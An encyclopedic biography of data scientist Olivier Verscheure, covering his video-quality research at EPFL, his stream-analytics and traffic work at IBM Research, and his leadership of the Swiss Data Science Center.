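# Olivier Verscheure: from EPFL and IBM Research to the Swiss Data Science Center

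## Career outline and doctoral research on video quality at EPFL

Olivier Verscheure, a computer scientist, has directed the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC), Switzerland's national centre for data science and artificial intelligence, since 2016. He studied electrical engineering in Belgium and Switzerland and earned a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne with research on video sent over computer networks. He then spent 17 years at IBM Research.

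According to EPFL's profile page, *Olivier Verscheure*, Verscheure received his doctorate in June 1999 and joined IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in New York State the following month. It dates his move to IBM's new research laboratory in Ireland to July 2010 and his appointment as executive director of the SDSC to May 2016. Parts of the profile are old (it still describes the SDSC as newly created), but the outline matches the University of Lausanne's lecturer page, *Olivier Verscheure*, which also gives 17 years at IBM in New York and Dublin.

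EPFL is the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, in French-speaking western Switzerland. ETH Zurich is its older counterpart in the German-speaking part of the country. Both are federal universities in the ETH Domain, a group that also includes research institutes such as the Paul Scherrer Institute and answers to the ETH Board. The two universities founded the SDSC together. IBM Research is the research division of IBM, the American computer company. It has its headquarters at the Watson center and laboratories in several other countries.

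It is slightly unclear whether he still holds the post. The centre's own biography, Swiss Data Science Center's *Olivier Verscheure*, has the word "Alumni" under his title, but the text still describes him as director. He was certainly in office early in 2026. The centre introduced him as executive director that January in *The SDSC is setting up an office at Biopôle in Epalinges* (2026), and a notice from western Switzerland's investment agency, GGBA's *The Swiss Data Science Center inaugurates its headquarters at Biopôle in Lausanne* (2026), names him as director at the opening in March. The "Alumni" label may be a mistake, or it may reflect a later change. According to the biography, he has also been on the board of Lonza, a Swiss supplier to the drug industry, since 2018. A business directory entry, The Org's *Olivier Verscheure*, dates a titular professorship at EPFL to March 2024.

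### Education and the Lausanne group

The best source for Verscheure's education is his biography at the end of *User-Oriented QoS in Packet Video Delivery*, a 1998 tutorial he wrote with Garcia and colleagues. He took a bachelor's degree at the Faculté Polytechnique de Mons in Belgium and a master's at EPFL, both in electrical engineering. In the summer of 1997 he was a visiting researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto, California. By the time of the tutorial, he was a doctoral candidate at EPFL's Institute for computer Communications and Applications.

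His thesis was probably *User-oriented QoS in MPEG-2 video delivery*. QoS, or quality of service, is how well a network delivers data, and "user-oriented" QoS is the quality the viewer perceives. MPEG-2 is the compression standard used for DVDs and much of digital television. The title appears in *Verscheure, Olivier*, his author record in EPFL's repository, and closely matches his research of those years, but the record does not identify the work as a thesis or list a supervisor. Jean-Pierre Hubaux, an associate professor who co-founded the institute, regularly wrote with him, but this does not establish that Hubaux supervised the doctorate.

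Verscheure and Hubaux were working together in EPFL's Telecommunication Services Group by 1996. That year, in *Perceptual Video Quality and Activity Metrics*, Verscheure and Hubaux (1996) presented a quality measure based on human vision and argued for using it to tune both the coding and the transmission of video. They then applied the idea to network design with Gbaguidi. In *A new flexible and modular QoS mapping framework based on psychophysics*, the three argued that there is no point in sending data that the viewer would never miss. Designers of quality-of-service systems had mostly focused on data transport and ignored research on perception.

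Hubaux spent the spring of 1998 on sabbatical at the Watson center, a little over a year before Verscheure took a job there. Any link between the sabbatical and the job would be a guess. By 2025 Hubaux was academic director of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, according to *Jean-Pierre Hubaux*, a profile from GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation.

### Why pixel error is a poor guide

Uncompressed television-quality video needs close to 170 megabits per second (Mbit/s). MPEG-2 reduces this to between 3 and 7 Mbit/s, in part by encoding some pictures in full and others only as differences from an earlier picture, or from an earlier and a later one. This compression makes the stream fragile. When the network loses a packet, the damage spreads across the picture to the next point where the decoder can resynchronise, and then into the later pictures that refer to the damaged one.

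How much of this does a viewer notice? Engineers commonly used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For ordinary 8-bit video it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the received ones. Every wrong pixel lowers the score, whether or not anyone can see the error. Human vision is more selective. Noise that would stand out against a clear sky can vanish in a patch of gravel, because the busy background raises the level at which the eye detects it. Vision scientists call this masking, and PSNR takes no account of it.

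Verscheure instead used the Moving Pictures Quality Metric (MPQM), which he had helped to develop with Christian van den Branden Lambrecht, another EPFL researcher. MPQM passes both the original video and the damaged copy through a bank of filters that imitate the visual cortex, where different groups of neurons respond to different levels of detail, orientations and speeds of change. For each filter, it computes the difference between the two outputs and weights it by the eye's sensitivity to contrast and by masking. It then combines the results into a score from 1 to 5, on a scale that engineers already used with human viewers. A score of 5 means the damage is imperceptible, 4 perceptible but not annoying, 3 slightly annoying, and 1 very annoying.

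### The 1999 experiment

Verscheure applied the metric with two colleagues at the institute, Pascal Frossard and Maher Hamdi. They examined how a video's bit rate and packet loss jointly affect the quality viewers see. They presented the work as *MPEG-2 Video Services over Packet Networks* at a Cambridge workshop in July 1998 and published the journal version, *User-Oriented QoS Analysis in MPEG-2 Video Delivery*, in 1999.

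They took four sequences of very different complexity ("Football", "News", "Ski" and "Barcelona") and encoded them at nine settings of the quantizer scale, from 6 to 48. The scale controls how coarsely the encoder rounds off picture detail, so a higher setting means a smaller file and a worse picture. A program then removed 188-byte packets at random, at rates between one in a hundred and one in ten million. A software decoder rebuilt the video, filling the gaps with estimates from neighbouring parts of the picture, and MPQM scored the result.

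Without packet loss, the score fell in a straight line as the quantizer scale rose. For "Barcelona", with M for the setting and Q for quality, the fitted line was

Q = 5.226 − 0.045 × M.

For "News", a simple head-and-shoulders scene, the slope was only −0.025, so coarse compression did it less harm. The bit rate R followed a power law, which for "Barcelona" was

R = 124.762 × M^(−1.116) Mbit/s.

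Setting 16 therefore gives about 5.65 Mbit/s and a quality of 4.5, halfway between "good" and "excellent". Setting 32 gives about 2.6 Mbit/s and a quality of 3.8, so the extra 3 Mbit/s at setting 16 raises quality by 0.7 of a point. Moving from setting 16 to setting 6 triples the bit rate to almost 17 Mbit/s but adds less than half a point. Quality saturates because, beyond some rate, the added bandwidth is wasted on detail that the viewer cannot see. PSNR reflects this saturation poorly.

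Packet loss adds a second term. Write L for the packet loss ratio, the share of packets that never arrive. Verscheure and his co-authors found that, at a fixed setting, quality falls in proportion to L, and that for "Barcelona" a single constant roughly covered the different bit rates:

Q = 5.226 − 0.045 × M − 33.9 × R × L.

The bit rate appears in the last term because packets have a fixed size. A stream with twice the bit rate has twice as many packets and, at the same loss ratio, loses twice as many per second, while the number of pictures per second stays the same. At a loss ratio of five in a thousand, the 5.65 Mbit/s version of "Barcelona" loses about 19 packets per second and the 2.6 Mbit/s version about 9.

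The table works the formulas through for six of the nine settings.

| Quantizer scale | Bit rate (Mbit/s) | Quality, no loss | Quality, 5 packets in 1,000 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.9 | 4.96 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 4.78 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 5.65 | 4.51 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.33 | 3.58 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 3.79 | 3.34 |
| 48 | 1.7 | 3.07 | 2.78 |

More bits always improve the picture in the third column, but in the fourth they help only up to a point. Moving from setting 32 to setting 20 improves the encoded picture by 0.54 of a point and adds 0.30 of loss damage, so the received picture is better overall. Moving from 16 to 10 improves the encoding by 0.27 but adds 0.66 of loss damage, so the received picture is worse. Setting 6 produces the best encoded picture in the table, but the worst received picture.

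In the simulations, the peak for "Barcelona" came at around 4 Mbit/s. The fitted formula puts it nearer 4.6, but the difference matters little because the curve is almost flat there (3.57 at 4 Mbit/s against 3.58 at the peak). A broadcaster who responds to complaints about picture quality by raising the bit rate may therefore make it worse. The effect could be stronger on real networks because, as Verscheure and colleagues pointed out in the 1998 tutorial, most losses come from congestion, so raising the bit rate may also raise the loss ratio.

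### How far the model can be trusted

In the 1999 article, Verscheure and colleagues described the best bit rate as "fairly independent" of the loss ratio, but this does not fit their own formula. For "Barcelona", the formula peaks at about 3.2 Mbit/s when one packet in a hundred is lost and at about 10.7 Mbit/s when one in a thousand is lost. The same passage recommends encoders that adjust their rate to follow the best working point as losses vary, which would hardly be necessary if that point stayed the same. The formula seems the better guide, at least to the direction of the effect, which is that the best bit rate rises as losses fall.

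The constant of −33.9 is also less precise than it looks. Separate fits at settings 28 and 32 gave slopes of about −168 and −98 against the loss ratio. Dividing each slope by the bit rate from the power law gives roughly −56 and −38, but the two results would match if the value were truly constant. The constants are also specific to one scene. For "Ski", the peak in the 1998 tutorial is near 6 Mbit/s at a loss of one in a thousand. The three researchers did not work out how to predict the constants from a scene's content, which a live encoder would have to do, and they named this as the next step.

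A more basic limit is that no viewers took part in the experiment. MPQM produced every quality score, so the results are only as good as its imitation of human vision. The compression results have some outside support, because a separate group had recently found the same straight-line relation with human viewers. The packet-loss results are less certain, because researchers had tested the vision model only on faint errors, up to two or three times the threshold of visibility, and lost packets leave far more obvious holes. Partly for this reason, Verscheure and his co-authors chose a decoder that patches the holes, assuming that most of the remaining damage would then fall within the model's range. That is plausible at low loss, but a lot to assume at one lost packet in a hundred, where the predicted scores drop furthest. A peak probably does exist, since it requires only that quality levels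 off and that damage grows with the number of lost packets. Human ratings would be needed to confirm its exact position.

### Frossard and the work that followed

Frossard, who had begun publishing with Verscheure in 1997 while finishing a master's degree at EPFL, built the model into a doctoral thesis, *Robust and Multiresolution Video Delivery* (2000). Its first part deals with forward error correction, in which the sender adds redundant packets so that the receiver can reconstruct missing ones. The sender has to divide a fixed bandwidth between these packets and picture detail. Frossard derived the best division from a fuller model of perceived quality that also covers how losses cluster in bursts, whereas the 1999 experiment had removed packets only one at a time.

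A second method in the thesis changes the video stream. The encoder adds restart points where a loss would do the most harm, so that errors stop spreading sooner. It also gives the most important packets extra protection. Frossard and Verscheure published both methods jointly.

Murat Kunt supervised that thesis. Verscheure, by then at IBM, sat on the jury, and Frossard credited him and EPFL researcher Pierre Vandergheynst in the acknowledgments with an "invaluable contribution". Verscheure and Frossard continued to collaborate after moving on from MPEG-2. EPFL's publication list includes joint papers by them as late as 2008, nine years after Verscheure left Lausanne for New York.

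## IBM Research in New York and Dublin, 1999–2016

At the Watson center, Verscheure at first stayed close to the subject of his doctorate. Most of the IBM papers up to 2005 in EPFL's list of his publications are about delivering video over networks, including keeping copies near viewers and encrypting streams that adapt to connection speed. Frossard co-wrote many of them. A 2005 paper with Lisa Amini and C.-Y. Lin turned to a new subject, filtering large numbers of video streams by their content. By 2006 Verscheure was publishing on systems that analyse many kinds of streams, and from 2007 to 2010 he managed Watson's Exploratory Stream Analytics group. Amini was senior manager of the Exploratory Stream Processing group before moving to Ireland, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Lisa Amini*.

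Stream processing means analysing data continuously as they arrive, without storing them all first. The user sets up a query once and the system applies it to new data, whereas a conventional database runs queries on data it has already stored. Stream processing suits data that arrive too fast to store, or that lose their value within minutes, such as the position of a bus.

IBM's research platform for this work was System S, which became the basis of the commercial product InfoSphere Streams. As Biem, Bouillet and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Traffic Information Management using Stream Computing* (2010), a programmer builds an application from small components called operators. One operator might discard faulty records, the next match each record to a map, and a third compute averages. A scheduler spreads the operators over a cluster of machines. Programmers can add a new analysis by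 attaching operators to an existing stream.

### Sharing computing power among classifiers

Many of these applications have to pick out a few items of interest from a large volume of data. They do so with classifiers, programs that assign each item to a category. They can split a hard question, such as whether a picture shows a baseball game, into a chain of easier ones. One classifier picks out pictures of team sports and passes them to another, which picks out baseball. This becomes difficult when data arrive faster than the machines can process them.

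Verscheure's group looked for a better remedy than the obvious one, load shedding, which means throwing away the excess. In a made-up example, 1,000 pictures arrive every second and 100 of them are wanted. The first classifier recognises 90% of the wanted pictures but also lets through 30% of the others, so it passes on 90 + 270 = 360. If the second classifier can handle only 200 per second, random shedding leaves it with about 50 of the wanted pictures. If the first classifier is made stricter, so that it recognises 70% of the wanted pictures and lets through 14% of the others, it passes on 70 + 126 = 196. The second classifier can handle all of these, so it receives 70 wanted pictures instead of 50. The chain therefore performs better even though the first classifier misses more wanted pictures.

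Engineers call such a setting an operating point. It fixes the probabilities of detecting a wanted item and of raising a false alarm. In *Resource Management for Networked Classifiers in Distributed Stream Mining Systems*, Turaga, Verscheure and colleagues (2006) treated a whole chain as one combined classifier with its own pair of probabilities, worked out how to divide computing power among the steps for the best overall result, and tried the method on telephone data. Deepak Turaga, the lead author, was an IBM colleague and one of Verscheure's most frequent co-authors in these years.

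When several classifier chains compete for the same machines, giving everything to the most productive chain could starve the rest. *Configuring Competing Classifier Chains in Distributed Stream Mining Systems* (Amini, Fu and colleagues, 2007) uses the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that selects the division with the highest product of the participants' gains over what each would have without an agreement. If two chains can share ten units of gain, a split of nine and one gives a product of 9, while an even split gives 25. The researchers tested their algorithms on chains that verify speakers' identities from real telephone recordings. The co-authors included Verscheure and Mihaela van der Schaar, an academic from outside IBM who worked with the group on several papers.

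Chains of classifiers can also branch into trees. In *Resource Constrained Stream Mining with Classifier Tree Topologies* (2008), Foo, Turaga and colleagues gave each classifier several operating points at once, so that it could treat confident and doubtful results differently. Their longer article, *Configuring Trees of Classifiers in Distributed Multimedia Stream Mining Systems* (2011), describes a test on sports video and reports "huge cost savings" over load shedding alone, where "cost" means a penalty for classification errors. When machines have spare capacity, the system can also copy doubtful items down more than one branch.

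### Pairing the two sides of an encrypted call

In *Finding "Who Is Talking to Whom" in VoIP Networks* (2006), Verscheure, Vlachos and colleagues also studied whether an eavesdropper could match the two ends of a voice over internet protocol (VoIP) phone call when the speech is encrypted and the callers are using an anonymity service. Their co-authors included Frossard and Eric Bouillet, another IBM researcher.

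The attack relies on the fact that VoIP phones save bandwidth by sending nothing when the speaker is silent. When the speaker talks, the phone cuts the speech into segments of 20 milliseconds, compresses and encrypts each one, and sends it in a packet. Each packet has an unencrypted header with a number identifying the stream and a timestamp. If two successive timestamps are 20 milliseconds apart, the person was talking, and a longer gap means a pause. An eavesdropper can therefore turn each stream into a row of ones (speech) and zeros (silence) without decrypting anything.

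People in conversation mostly take turns, so the two rows should be near opposites. For streams A and B, the researchers measured this with the score

S(A, B) = (moments when A speaks and B is silent) / (moments when A speaks or B is silent, or both).

In their own example, A is 11100110 and B is 00010001. A speaks while B is silent at five moments. Both are silent at one more, which counts only in the denominator, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Moments when only B speaks do not count, so the score differs in the other direction, where S(B, A) is 2/3.

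Early in a call the scores are unreliable, partly because so many conversations open with the same exchange of greetings. The researchers' algorithm waits until one candidate stands out. It compares the best score, m₁, with the second best, m₂, and with the average c of the remaining candidates after removing a few extreme ones at each end. It declares a match when

m₁ − m₂ > f × (m₂ − c),

where f sets the level of caution. With f at 2/3 and scores of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, the lead of 0.15 exceeds the required 0.10 and the algorithm pairs the streams. It then removes both from the search, which saves computing time.

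The test data were 500 real five-minute telephone conversations from Switchboard, a standard collection for speech research, which gave 1,000 one-way streams. The researchers converted the recordings into VoIP packets, sent them over a local network and captured them again. Choosing the best score for every stream gave about 90% accuracy after two minutes, and 982 correct matches and 18 wrong ones after five. The cautious algorithm, with f at 2/3, matched 972 streams correctly and 6 incorrectly, and left 24 undecided. (These add up to 1,002, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) With f at 1, it made no wrong matches in the tests with network delay, but after two and a half minutes it had paired only about half the streams. Delay had little effect on accuracy. Even when it averaged 240 milliseconds, the algorithm with f at 2/3 matched 960 streams correctly, because long stretches of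 speech and silence matter most.

These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. All the calls began together, no packets were lost, and every stream had its partner in the pool. A real eavesdropper would have to find pairs among many more calls, although knowing that the two sides of a call start at nearly the same time would help. The eavesdropper would also need to capture both streams, and phones that keep transmitting during silences would not reveal the pattern. Computing power would not be an obstacle at this scale, since the scores for 1,000 streams take up about 4 megabytes of memory.

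Encryption protects what people say but may still reveal who is talking to whom, which can be sensitive when, for instance, one of the callers is a journalist's source. Verscheure and his co-authors wrote that they wanted to raise awareness of this weakness, not suggest ways to intercept calls for malicious purposes. Still, IBM obtained a patent in 2010 on a related method for conversations with more than two parties, and Verscheure was one of the inventors. A journal version by Vlachos, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2009) again reports 97% accuracy after five minutes. Its abstract refers to 1,000 conversations, but the identical result suggests that these may be the same 1,000 streams. Much later, Verscheure worked on protecting sensitive data again, in Switzerland.

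### Stockholm's traffic

At SIGMOD, a leading database conference, the group presented a prototype traffic system for Stockholm built on its platform (Biem, Bouillet and colleagues, 2010, *IBM Infosphere Streams For Scalable, Real-time, Intelligent Transportation Services*). They developed it with Haris Koutsopoulos, a transport researcher at Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology.

The companion article in which Biem and colleagues explained System S also describes the data, some 170 million GPS readings from about 1,500 taxis and 400 trucks during 2008. Taxis reported once a minute, but less often with passengers aboard, to protect the passengers' privacy. Trucks reported every 30 seconds and included their speed and heading. The application cleaned the readings, matched them to the road map, and computed the median speed and number of vehicles for each stretch of road. From these it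 estimated travel times and the fastest routes. The route search used A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, adapted so that the weight of each road depended on when the driver would reach it.

The system could process more than 120,000 GPS readings per second on four servers, against a map of over 600,000 road segments. Stockholm supplied about 1,000 readings per minute, so the system had roughly 7,000 times the capacity the city needed.

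The evidence that drivers would benefit is weaker. Using live taxi data from December 2009 to March 2010, the researchers found that the journey time between central Stockholm and Arlanda Airport varied considerably by day and hour. They also computed the best route between two points in the city centre for 50 departure times. The route changed often, sometimes using small streets as shortcuts, but they had picked these two points because the route changed so much. They concluded that live information could bring "massive savings of time and energy", but in the companion article they did not compare their estimated travel times with actual journeys or measure how much time a driver would save.

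### Verscheure's role in the Irish laboratory

IBM announced its Smarter Cities Technology Centre in Dublin on 24 March 2010, according to Silicon Republic's *IBM to create 200 Dublin jobs in 'smart cities' venture* (2010). The centre was to help cities manage their transport, water, energy and communications. IBM planned to create up to 200 jobs and invest up to €66 million over three years, with support from IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies. Verscheure arrived in July 2010.

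His biographies differ on his role at the laboratory. The Swiss Data Science Center says he "co-created and co-directed" it. According to his EPFL profile, he had a "major consulting role" to its director while the laboratory was being set up, and led a team of about 40 researchers, software engineers and managers. The University of Lausanne says only that he led several scientific teams during his time at IBM.

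Amini was the founding director of IBM Research Ireland from 2010 to 2013, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and The Irish Times' *Anchoring theory to a Smarter product* also names her as head of the laboratory. Eleni Pratsini was director by the time IBM and University College Dublin launched a joint research programme on smarter cities.

The EPFL version fits these records best, and it is plausible because Verscheure and Amini had been writing papers together since 2002. "Co-created" is a fair description of someone who advised the founding director and built up a large team. The Irish Times put the laboratory's staff at just over 100 at one point, so a team of 40 would have been a substantial part of it. "Co-directed" is harder to justify, unless it loosely means that he was one of several senior managers.

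### Dublin's buses

Bouillet also moved to Dublin, and the team soon applied the Stockholm approach to the city's buses. In *System and analytics for continuously assessing transport systems* (2011), Gasparini, Bouillet and colleagues described a system they had built for Dublin City Council. The co-authors included Verscheure and two members of the council's staff.

The fleet had about 1,000 buses, 4,691 stops and 631 routes, counting variations of the same line. Each bus sent its GPS position every 20 seconds on average, and the whole fleet sent about 50 records per second at peak times. These are the "sparse and noisy observations" of the paper's full title. A bus can pass through several short stretches of road between two reports, GPS positions are inexact, and some buses transmit the wrong route number or destination, typically when out of service.

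Gasparini and colleagues first had the system discard records that were too old or outside the area. It then placed each bus on a route, with more confidence as it received more positions, and estimated the bus's direction and a smoothed speed. It excluded buses whose movements did not fit their stated route. After this cleaning, about 25 records per second remained.

The next step was to estimate how long a bus needs for each segment of road. If a bus moves a distance δx in a time δt, then δt/δx is its travel time per metre. For every segment of length d along the way, the system calculated

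new estimate = (1 − α) × d × δt/δx + α × old estimate.

The weight α is at most 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the old estimate ages. Suppose the stored time for a 200-metre segment is 40 seconds, and a bus then takes 90 seconds to cover 300 metres that include it. At that pace, the segment takes 60 seconds. If the stored value is fresh, the new estimate is 50 seconds, halfway between the two. If it is very old, the system ignores it and uses 60.

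The system predicted when a bus would reach a stop from the bus's position and the travel times for the road segments ahead. A delay on one route therefore changed the predictions for every other route that used the same road. If a bus stopped reporting its position, the system estimated it from the bus's last known average speed, and removed the bus from a stop's list once it should have arrived.

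The experiments measured the system's computing performance. It updated its estimates less than a second after receiving a record and used, on average, only 2.5% of the processing power of a single eight-core server. The researchers did not compare predicted arrival times with actual ones, even though they called reliable predictions crucial for passengers and had the GPS records needed to check them. Because the method relies on recent conditions, it would also be slow to anticipate the start of the rush hour. The team planned to address this with a model of the usual speed on each road by hour and type of day, and to add data from sensors under the road surface at more than 600 intersections.

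EPFL's online publication list shows that the work continued with a 2011 paper on a journey planner that takes uncertainty into account and a 2013 paper on combining data from different traffic sensors. In 2015 Verscheure, Bouillet and seven others, with Rahul Nair listed first, published *Data as a Resource: Real-time Predictive Analytics for Bus Bunching*. Bunching happens when a late bus has more passengers to pick up at each stop, falls further behind as they board, and is eventually caught by the bus behind it. Predicting it is harder than estimating when one bus will arrive, because it depends on the gap between two buses, and small errors about either can hide a closing gap. A useful forecast must also come early enough for a controller to hold one of the buses back.

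### Patents and awards

Verscheure's EPFL profile credits him with more than 40 US and international patents, nearly 100 research papers, over 2,400 citations, two IBM Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards and two best-paper awards. The figures are undated, and the citation count, like other parts of the profile, is probably years out of date.

The figure of "more than 40 patents" is too high based on the profile, which lists 46 items but only 22 as granted patents. The other 24 are "patent disclosures", meaning inventions for which IBM had filed paperwork. Several of these have the same titles as granted patents on the list, and two appear twice. Some of the remaining applications may have succeeded later. The granted patents range from video compression and stream scheduling to testing computer chips and cleaning bus data.

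## Founding and directing the Swiss Data Science Center

Verscheure took charge of the SDSC in May 2016, nine months before its official opening. The ETH Board had launched a national data science initiative the year before and made data science a strategic field for 2017–2020. According to EPFL's *Switzerland Launches a National Center for Data Science*, the Board wanted researchers in all disciplines to adopt data science faster, and wanted Switzerland to stay competitive as most leading universities invested in dedicated centres. The initiative consisted of the SDSC and new master's courses in data science at EPFL and ETH Zurich. Edouard Bugnion, a computer scientist at EPFL, was the programme's deputy scientific director.

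The centre's task was partly to bring together people who rarely met. A hospital may hold years of patient records that nobody on its staff can analyse, while a statistician who could analyse them has no access and does not know which medical questions matter. CSCS, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, published a mission statement that refers to a gap between those who create data, those who develop tools to analyse them, and those who could extract value from them. Verscheure's traffic projects in Stockholm and Dublin had needed a similar mix of people.

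The two universities inaugurated the SDSC in Bern on 6 February 2017. Their presidents, Lino Guzzella of ETH Zurich and Martin Vetterli of EPFL, made the opening remarks, and Jure Leskovec, a Stanford professor and chief scientist at Pinterest, gave the main speech. The universities planned a team of 30 to 40 data scientists, computer scientists and subject experts in Lausanne and Zurich. The announcement did not include a budget.

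### From a data platform to a pool of experts

Under the original plan, which is still on Verscheure's EPFL profile, the centre would place data scientists close to research groups, offer hosted software that provided "Insights-as-a-Service", and build a community for sharing tools and methods.

At the inauguration, the hosted software, called the "Insights Factory", received the most attention. Researchers would find data on a single website that others had already checked, calibrated and anonymised, and analyse them there with ready-made tools. The SDSC would act as a cloud-computing provider. The website would run on machines belonging to CSCS, cloud companies and SWITCH, the foundation that provides network and computing services to Swiss universities.

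Renku, the platform the centre went on to develop, seems more modest than a one-stop shop. It is open-source software that lets researchers work on an analysis together and lets others reproduce it. According to the centre's *SDSC News* (2025), a second version, Renku 2.0, was introduced in June 2025. A notice on *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions*, a project page on the older RenkuLab service, said that the service's code storage would close in January 2026 and that users should move their files to GitHub or another outside platform.

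The Swiss Data Science Center now mainly offers its staff's time. It advertises help on its website with every stage of a data project, from collecting the data to putting a finished model to use, and its clients include companies, hospitals and public administrations as well as university laboratories. The 2016 plan listed data scientists working alongside research groups first and the Renku platform second, and Renku is now a small part of the centre's work. Of the 50 projects chosen in the centre's first national calls, only eight were specifically about using or extending the platform.

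### How a collaborative project works

Most of these collaborations begin with a yearly competition. In the 2025 round, applicants had to submit a pre-proposal by 27 October, according to *SDSC National Call for Collaborative Data Science Research Projects* (2025), a notice from USI, the university in Lugano. The SDSC planned to invite the best applicants on 19 December to submit full proposals by 27 February 2026. It would announce its decision on 19 June, and projects would start between September and December 2026.

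The SDSC supports the winners "in kind", paying one of its own data scientists to work on the project rather than giving them money. It usually provides half a full-time post for up to two years, although the rules in the Swiss Data Science Center's *Second SDSC National Calls* (2025) allow more for larger projects. The centre also pays for the computing that its staff need, but not for heavy simulations that generate new data or for long-term storage of the results.

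The rules allow three kinds of project:

- Research projects need new or specially adapted methods and last up to two years.
- Infrastructure projects build software or data systems that other researchers can reuse. They can start with a prototype phase of three to six months.
- End-user innovation projects turn existing research into something that a public body or company can use, and last up to a year.

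The main applicant must come from a Swiss university or research institute, a federal or cantonal administration, or a non-governmental organisation. Private companies can join only the innovation projects, as partners that put the results into practice.

The Swiss Data Science Center announced the results of its second National Calls in August 2026, in *The SDSC to support 31 projects through its second National Calls* (2026). It accepted 16 research projects, 4 innovation projects and 11 infrastructure projects, 8 of them at the proof-of-concept stage. The criteria included originality, feasibility, benefit to science and society, and whether the resulting data and tools would last. The previous round was larger, and the centre's *The SDSC to support 50 data science and AI projects* (2025) reports that it drew 124 pre-proposals, of which about 40% succeeded.

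### Forecasting avalanche danger

An early project with the Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) in Davos began as a research question and led to a tool in daily use. At five o'clock every winter afternoon, the SLF publishes a bulletin that rates the next day's avalanche danger across the Swiss Alps from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Forecasters get more data from weather stations, snow models and observers in the mountains than they can look through. They also cannot fully check their forecasts afterwards, because the danger level is a judgement that no instrument can measure.

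The project, DEAPSnow, began in 2019 on the initiative of the SLF's director, Jürg Schweizer. Cristina Pérez-Guillén, a physicist at the SLF, trained the models with Michele Volpi, Tasko Olevski, Guillaume Obozinski and Fernando Pérez-Cruz of the SDSC. *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2022) used data from 23 winters. For each station and day, it combined weather measurements with the output of SNOWPACK, a physical model that simulates the layers of the snow cover.

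They fed these data to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests (for instance, whether more than a certain amount of snow has fallen in three days) and outputs a danger level, and the forest combines the trees' results. The SDSC team also tried neural networks, but Volpi and Olevski (2021) explained in *DEAPSnow* that random forests worked best on such varied data.

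Training the classifier required the correct danger level for each past day, but no such record exists. The researchers trained one version on the levels in the published bulletins, which are sometimes wrong. They trained a second on a subset about a tenth of the size, which they trusted more because other evidence supported the published level. In a few cases, they corrected the level themselves.

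The first version predicted the right level in 74% to 76% of cases and the second in 72% to 78%. The official forecasts agree with trained observers' same-day assessments about 76% of the time. Always predicting "moderate", the most common level, would have matched the bulletins in about 41% of cases. An earlier model for the whole of the Swiss Alps, from 2001, reached 52%.

The two figures of around 76% measure different things, so they do not show that the program is as good as the experts. The classifier used weather measured during the day itself, whereas forecasters have to make their forecasts the evening before. Its score also depends on agreement with levels that forecasters had mostly set, so it could score well by repeating their habits.

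In a trial under real conditions during the winter of 2020/21, a server produced new predictions every three hours, and a forecaster examined them after finishing the official bulletin. Volpi and Olevski reported that the model remained accurate. According to Sciena's *AI* (2024), the avalanche service began consulting the model during its deliberations in the winter of 2023/24, after three years of testing.

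Frank Techel, one of the forecasters, told Sciena that "the models make different mistakes to us". That is probably the model's main value, because the forecasters have a reason to look again when its rating differs from theirs. If the forecasters and the model were each right 76% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 6% of cases. The true figure is surely higher, because the model was trained on the forecasters' ratings.

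The model covers only dry-snow avalanches and lacks the field reports that forecasters use. Level 5 is so rare that the researchers had to merge it with level 4. The Swiss Data Science Center's *RAvaFcast* describes a follow-up project that extends the predictions from individual stations to a map of the whole country and then to the regions used in the bulletin.

### Funding and growth

For its first eight years, the SDSC was a temporary priority programme of the ETH Domain, and most of its projects were with EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Domain's research institutes. On 1 January 2025 it became a national research infrastructure with a mandate to serve the whole country. The ETH Board allocated CHF 60 million for 2025–2028, or CHF 15 million a year, according to the Swiss Data Science Center's *The SDSC transitions to a National Research Infrastructure* (2025).

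By then the centre had a third site, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Villigen, and had grown to several times its planned size. It reported a staff of 120 specialists in March 2026 and about 130 in a biography of Verscheure that was online that December. The Board's money comes to CHF 125,000 a year for each of 120 people, which would leave little after salaries, so the centre presumably depends on other income as well. Verscheure said in 2025 that companies, hospitals, charities and public administrations were independently funding some of its work.

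The canton of Vaud, which includes Lausanne, is contributing CHF 7.5 million between 2024 and 2028. EPFL's *The SDSC moves to Biopôle thanks to Vaud Canton's support* divides this into CHF 500,000 for a pilot project and CHF 7 million for a joint innovation programme. The CHF 7 million probably includes the CHF 1.5 million a year for project calls, because four years at that rate total CHF 6 million. GGBA describes the money for project calls as additional to the CHF 7.5 million, probably because of a misreading.

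The pilot project, ENERBAT, concerned more than 500 buildings owned by the canton, which wants to make them carbon-neutral by 2040. The SDSC and its partners first estimated how much energy each building needs, using statistical models to fill in missing details. They then looked for the cheapest combination of measures, such as insulation, heat pumps and solar panels, that would bring the buildings' total emissions below a set limit. The Swiss Data Science Center's *Canton de Vaud* lists the project as completed. The emission cuts are still projections, and their size will depend on which renovations the canton carries out.

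Unlike the national calls, the Vaud programme lets firms lead a project and receive money as well as expertise, up to CHF 125,000. It is also more competitive, with 58 proposals for five places in the first call, according to the Etat de Vaud, the cantonal government. In *The biggest mistake*, an interview on kmu.admin.ch, the federal government's website for small businesses, Silvia Quarteroni of the SDSC said that two engineers usually work with each firm for six or twelve months. An external jury assesses the applications. The firm's own IT department or a contractor normally deploys the finished system.

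The canton's support also paid for new premises. On 12 March 2026 the centre opened its headquarters at Biopôle, a life-sciences campus on the edge of Lausanne. In its press release, the Swiss Data Science Center (2026) called this its first space independent of EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute. Verscheure said being close to hospitals, companies and cantonal offices would help the centre work with them.

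### Agreements with public bodies

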